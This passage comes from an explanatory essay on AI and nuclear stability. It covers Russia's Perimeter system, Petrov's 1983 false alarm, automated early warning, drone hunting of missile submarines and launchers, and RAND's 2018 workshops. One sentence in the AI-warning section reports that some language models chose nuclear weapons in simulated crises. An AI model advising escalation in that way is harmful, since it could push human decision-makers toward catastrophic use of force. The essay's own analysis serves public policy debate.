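Perimeter could have made a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure that someone will avenge them have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. But it could hardly deter an American attack while Moscow kept it secret, since the enemy has to see a commitment to be deterred by it, as in Schelling's example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. A fully automatic version would also have been dangerous in a crisis. Geist and Lohn point out that a large automatic response is well suited to deterring an attack out of the blue, but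 is likely to lead to disaster when both sides are moving nuclear forces to send signals.

Accounts still differ over how automatic Perimeter was. Russian media say it remains in service and uses some kind of AI, but Moscow benefits if its enemies believe this, true or not. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Geography and forces explain much of the difference, since Russia depends more on land-based missiles and has worried more about losing its leaders in a first strike.

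### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the glow of missile engines.

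Orlando writes that Petrov took no action, and that a report from him would almost certainly have led his superiors to order a launch. Both claims are open to doubt. In other accounts, Petrov telephoned his superiors to say the alarm was false. He also had no authority to launch anything. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no one would have decided to use nuclear weapons because of a single warning system. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but some historians also doubt that Petrov alone prevented a war. Ground radars had detected no missiles, and more senior officers might have noticed that.

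Whatever his superiors would have done, Petrov used knowledge that the satellites could not provide. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little such knowledge to weigh against what its computer reported.

Political knowledge can also help people recognize a false alarm. Orlando recounts that in October 1960, an American radar in Greenland warned of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty after its signals bounced off the rising Moon. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack unlikely.

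### AI in nuclear warning

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that American early-warning systems are already partly automated, but people still interpret their output. In 2024, the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. Other software could look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. A similar check might have warned the Gettysburg's crew about their identification equipment.

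AI could therefore make a mistaken launch less likely while leaving the decision with people. The danger is that they come to rely on it. Agahi notes that software may detect a launch correctly but lack the political context needed to judge whether it is an attack. Geist and Lohn add that an enemy might find a pattern of launches that the software wrongly classifies as harmless, and then be tempted to strike first. Some language models chose nuclear weapons in simulated crises, which suggests that software that advises on what to do next raises further problems.

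It is not clear how far the United States has gone in using AI for nuclear missions. Strategic Command's commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Scharre and Depp say that nuclear uses are getting lower priority than others, such as intelligence analysis and planning. Both statements can be true, because the commander was talking about interpreting large amounts of data. But some of that data could well be critical to the president's decision, and the 2022 promise covers such information.

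### How conventional drones could threaten a nuclear force

A country has a **secure second strike** if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide this because they are hard to find. To remove it, an attacker would have to find and track them, then destroy nearly all of them at once. Autonomous machines could help with each step, and conventional warheads might be enough to destroy them.

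**Detection** is mostly a problem of sensor range. Suppose missile submarines patrol five million square kilometres of ocean, and an underwater drone can detect one 5 kilometres away. Each drone then covers about 79 square kilometres, so covering the whole area would take at least 64,000 drones. With a range of 20 kilometres, about 4,000 would be enough. Better software can pick out fainter sounds from the noise of the sea, but only if those sounds reach the drone. An attacker could also use far fewer drones by waiting outside the submarines' home port instead of searching the ocean.

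**Tracking** has to be continuous because the target keeps moving. A submarine travelling at only 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 180,000 square kilometres a day after the drone loses it. Machines have an advantage here because they don't tire. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built an uncrewed ship called Sea Hunter to follow quiet diesel-electric submarines for months. But if the pursuer uses active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects their echoes, the submarine's crew can hear it and could call for help or release a decoy. It is also hard to get reports from an underwater drone, because radio barely penetrates seawater.

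Mobile missile launchers are difficult to hit even when the attacker knows where they were a few minutes ago. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after ten minutes. In RAND modelling described by Geist and Lohn, covering a single launcher with a ten-minute flight time would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. With nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby, one or two warheads would be enough, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might work.

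Conventional weapons gain the most from autonomy at this stage. If a launcher could be anywhere within a 2-kilometre radius and a bomb has to land within 50 metres of it, covering the area would take at least 1,600 bombs. One weapon might be enough if it could search the area and recognise the launcher. The same ability would help a drone find a launcher in a conventional war.

The whole sequence then has to work against every target. Suppose the attacker detects 95 percent of the submarines, keeps track of 90 percent of those and sinks 90 percent of the ones it tracks. Its chance of sinking any one submarine is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77 percent. If the outcome for each submarine is independent of the others, the chance of sinking all of them falls quickly as their number rises.

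| Chance of destroying each submarine | Both, if two are at sea | All, if eight are at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% |

Even in the bottom row, there is an 8 percent chance that at least one of the eight submarines survives, perhaps with 80 warheads. Few leaders would accept that risk in peacetime. But a country with two submarines at sea has much more to fear than one with eight, and its leaders do not know which row applies to them.

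### RAND's workshops and later arguments

Geist and Lohn based their 2018 report on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 with experts on AI and nuclear security. The 15 to 19 participants in each workshop considered the period up to 2040. They generally agreed that AI could undermine nuclear stability but disagreed about how.

Workshop participants disagreed most usefully about tracking. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could let a country find and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in AI-generated fakes, thought the rival could always fool the software. At the third workshop, participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI.

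The report sorts these opinions into three camps. "Complacents" doubted that AI would have enough data to overcome decoys and the complexity of nuclear war. "Alarmists" worried that even a system that barely worked would frighten a rival or fail in use. "Subversionists" expected countries to trick each other's AI. This might protect hidden missiles, but it might also persuade an attacker that it could escape retaliation.

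Geist and Lohn conclude that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works, because its owner may trust it too much and a rival cannot safely assume it will fail. Their argument about incentives is persuasive, but the workshops are not evidence that such a system is feasible. They collected opinions from invited experts, and the detailed modelling covered mobile missiles on land. Software has improved greatly since 2017, which weakens the Complacents' doubts about AI itself but does much less to overcome the physical limits on tracking submarines by sound.

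Later studies differ on how well submarines can stay hidden. Owen Cote argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that American missile submarines remained very hard to find, while Russian and Chinese ones were more exposed to American detection. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, as many kinds of sensor improved together. Cote's argument is stronger for the near future, because it rests on submarines and sensors that already exist. But if he is right, Chinese leaders still have reason to worry that the United States could find their submarines.

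### A ship's gun and a submarine hunter

A Phalanx does not help with any of the three steps. It cannot detect a submarine underwater, leave its ship to follow one or hit anything more than about a mile away. A mistaken shot could still cause a crisis, but no government has to worry about losing its nuclear deterrent to the gun.

Suppose instead that the Navy protects its carriers with armed underwater drones that follow China's conventionally armed attack submarines. One drone detects a nuclear missile submarine leaving the same base and follows it by mistake. American commanders may not be targeting China's nuclear forces, but Chinese commanders who discover the drone would see a weapon trailing one of the few submarines that guarantee their ability to retaliate. If the drone sank the submarine during a conventional war, Beijing might conclude that a nuclear attack was next.

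Requiring a person to approve each shot would reduce the risk of that sinking. It would not remove the threat, because even an unarmed drone could report the submarine's position and leave a person to order the attack. Where the drone goes and what it follows may therefore matter more for nuclear stability than who fires.

Rivals can respond by building more missiles, launching sooner or automating their own forces. Geist and Lohn think Russian fears about the survival of mobile missiles contributed to Moscow's interest in launching during an attack instead of after it. They also describe Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to find its own way past American defences. American missile defences also worried Moscow, so autonomous sensors were not the only cause. But the example shows how an American effort to find nuclear weapons could lead another country to give people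 less control over its own.

American nuclear strategy has encouraged such fears. Under a long-standing requirement called damage limitation, US forces must be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are launched. The Arms Control Association argues that this gives Russia and China a reason to launch earlier in a crisis. NBC News reported in August that Colby's review would put less emphasis on the requirement. That change would weaken one argument for hunting missile submarines, but the Navy would still want drones that can hunt other submarines, and China would have to plan for what those drones could do.

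AI may also help the United States stop missiles before launch by predicting when an enemy is preparing to fire and disrupting its equipment. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that assurances about a human in the loop have distracted attention from these "left of launch" operations. Even if a person approved every step of such an operation, the other side could still conclude that it was about to lose its deterrent.

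Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile missile launchers. This could work on land, because an attacker would need to be close and satellites can watch airfields and missile bases. At sea, the United States could promise to keep armed drones out of the waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol. But it would give up some chances to find attack submarines there, and China would find it very hard to check whether the drones had stayed away.
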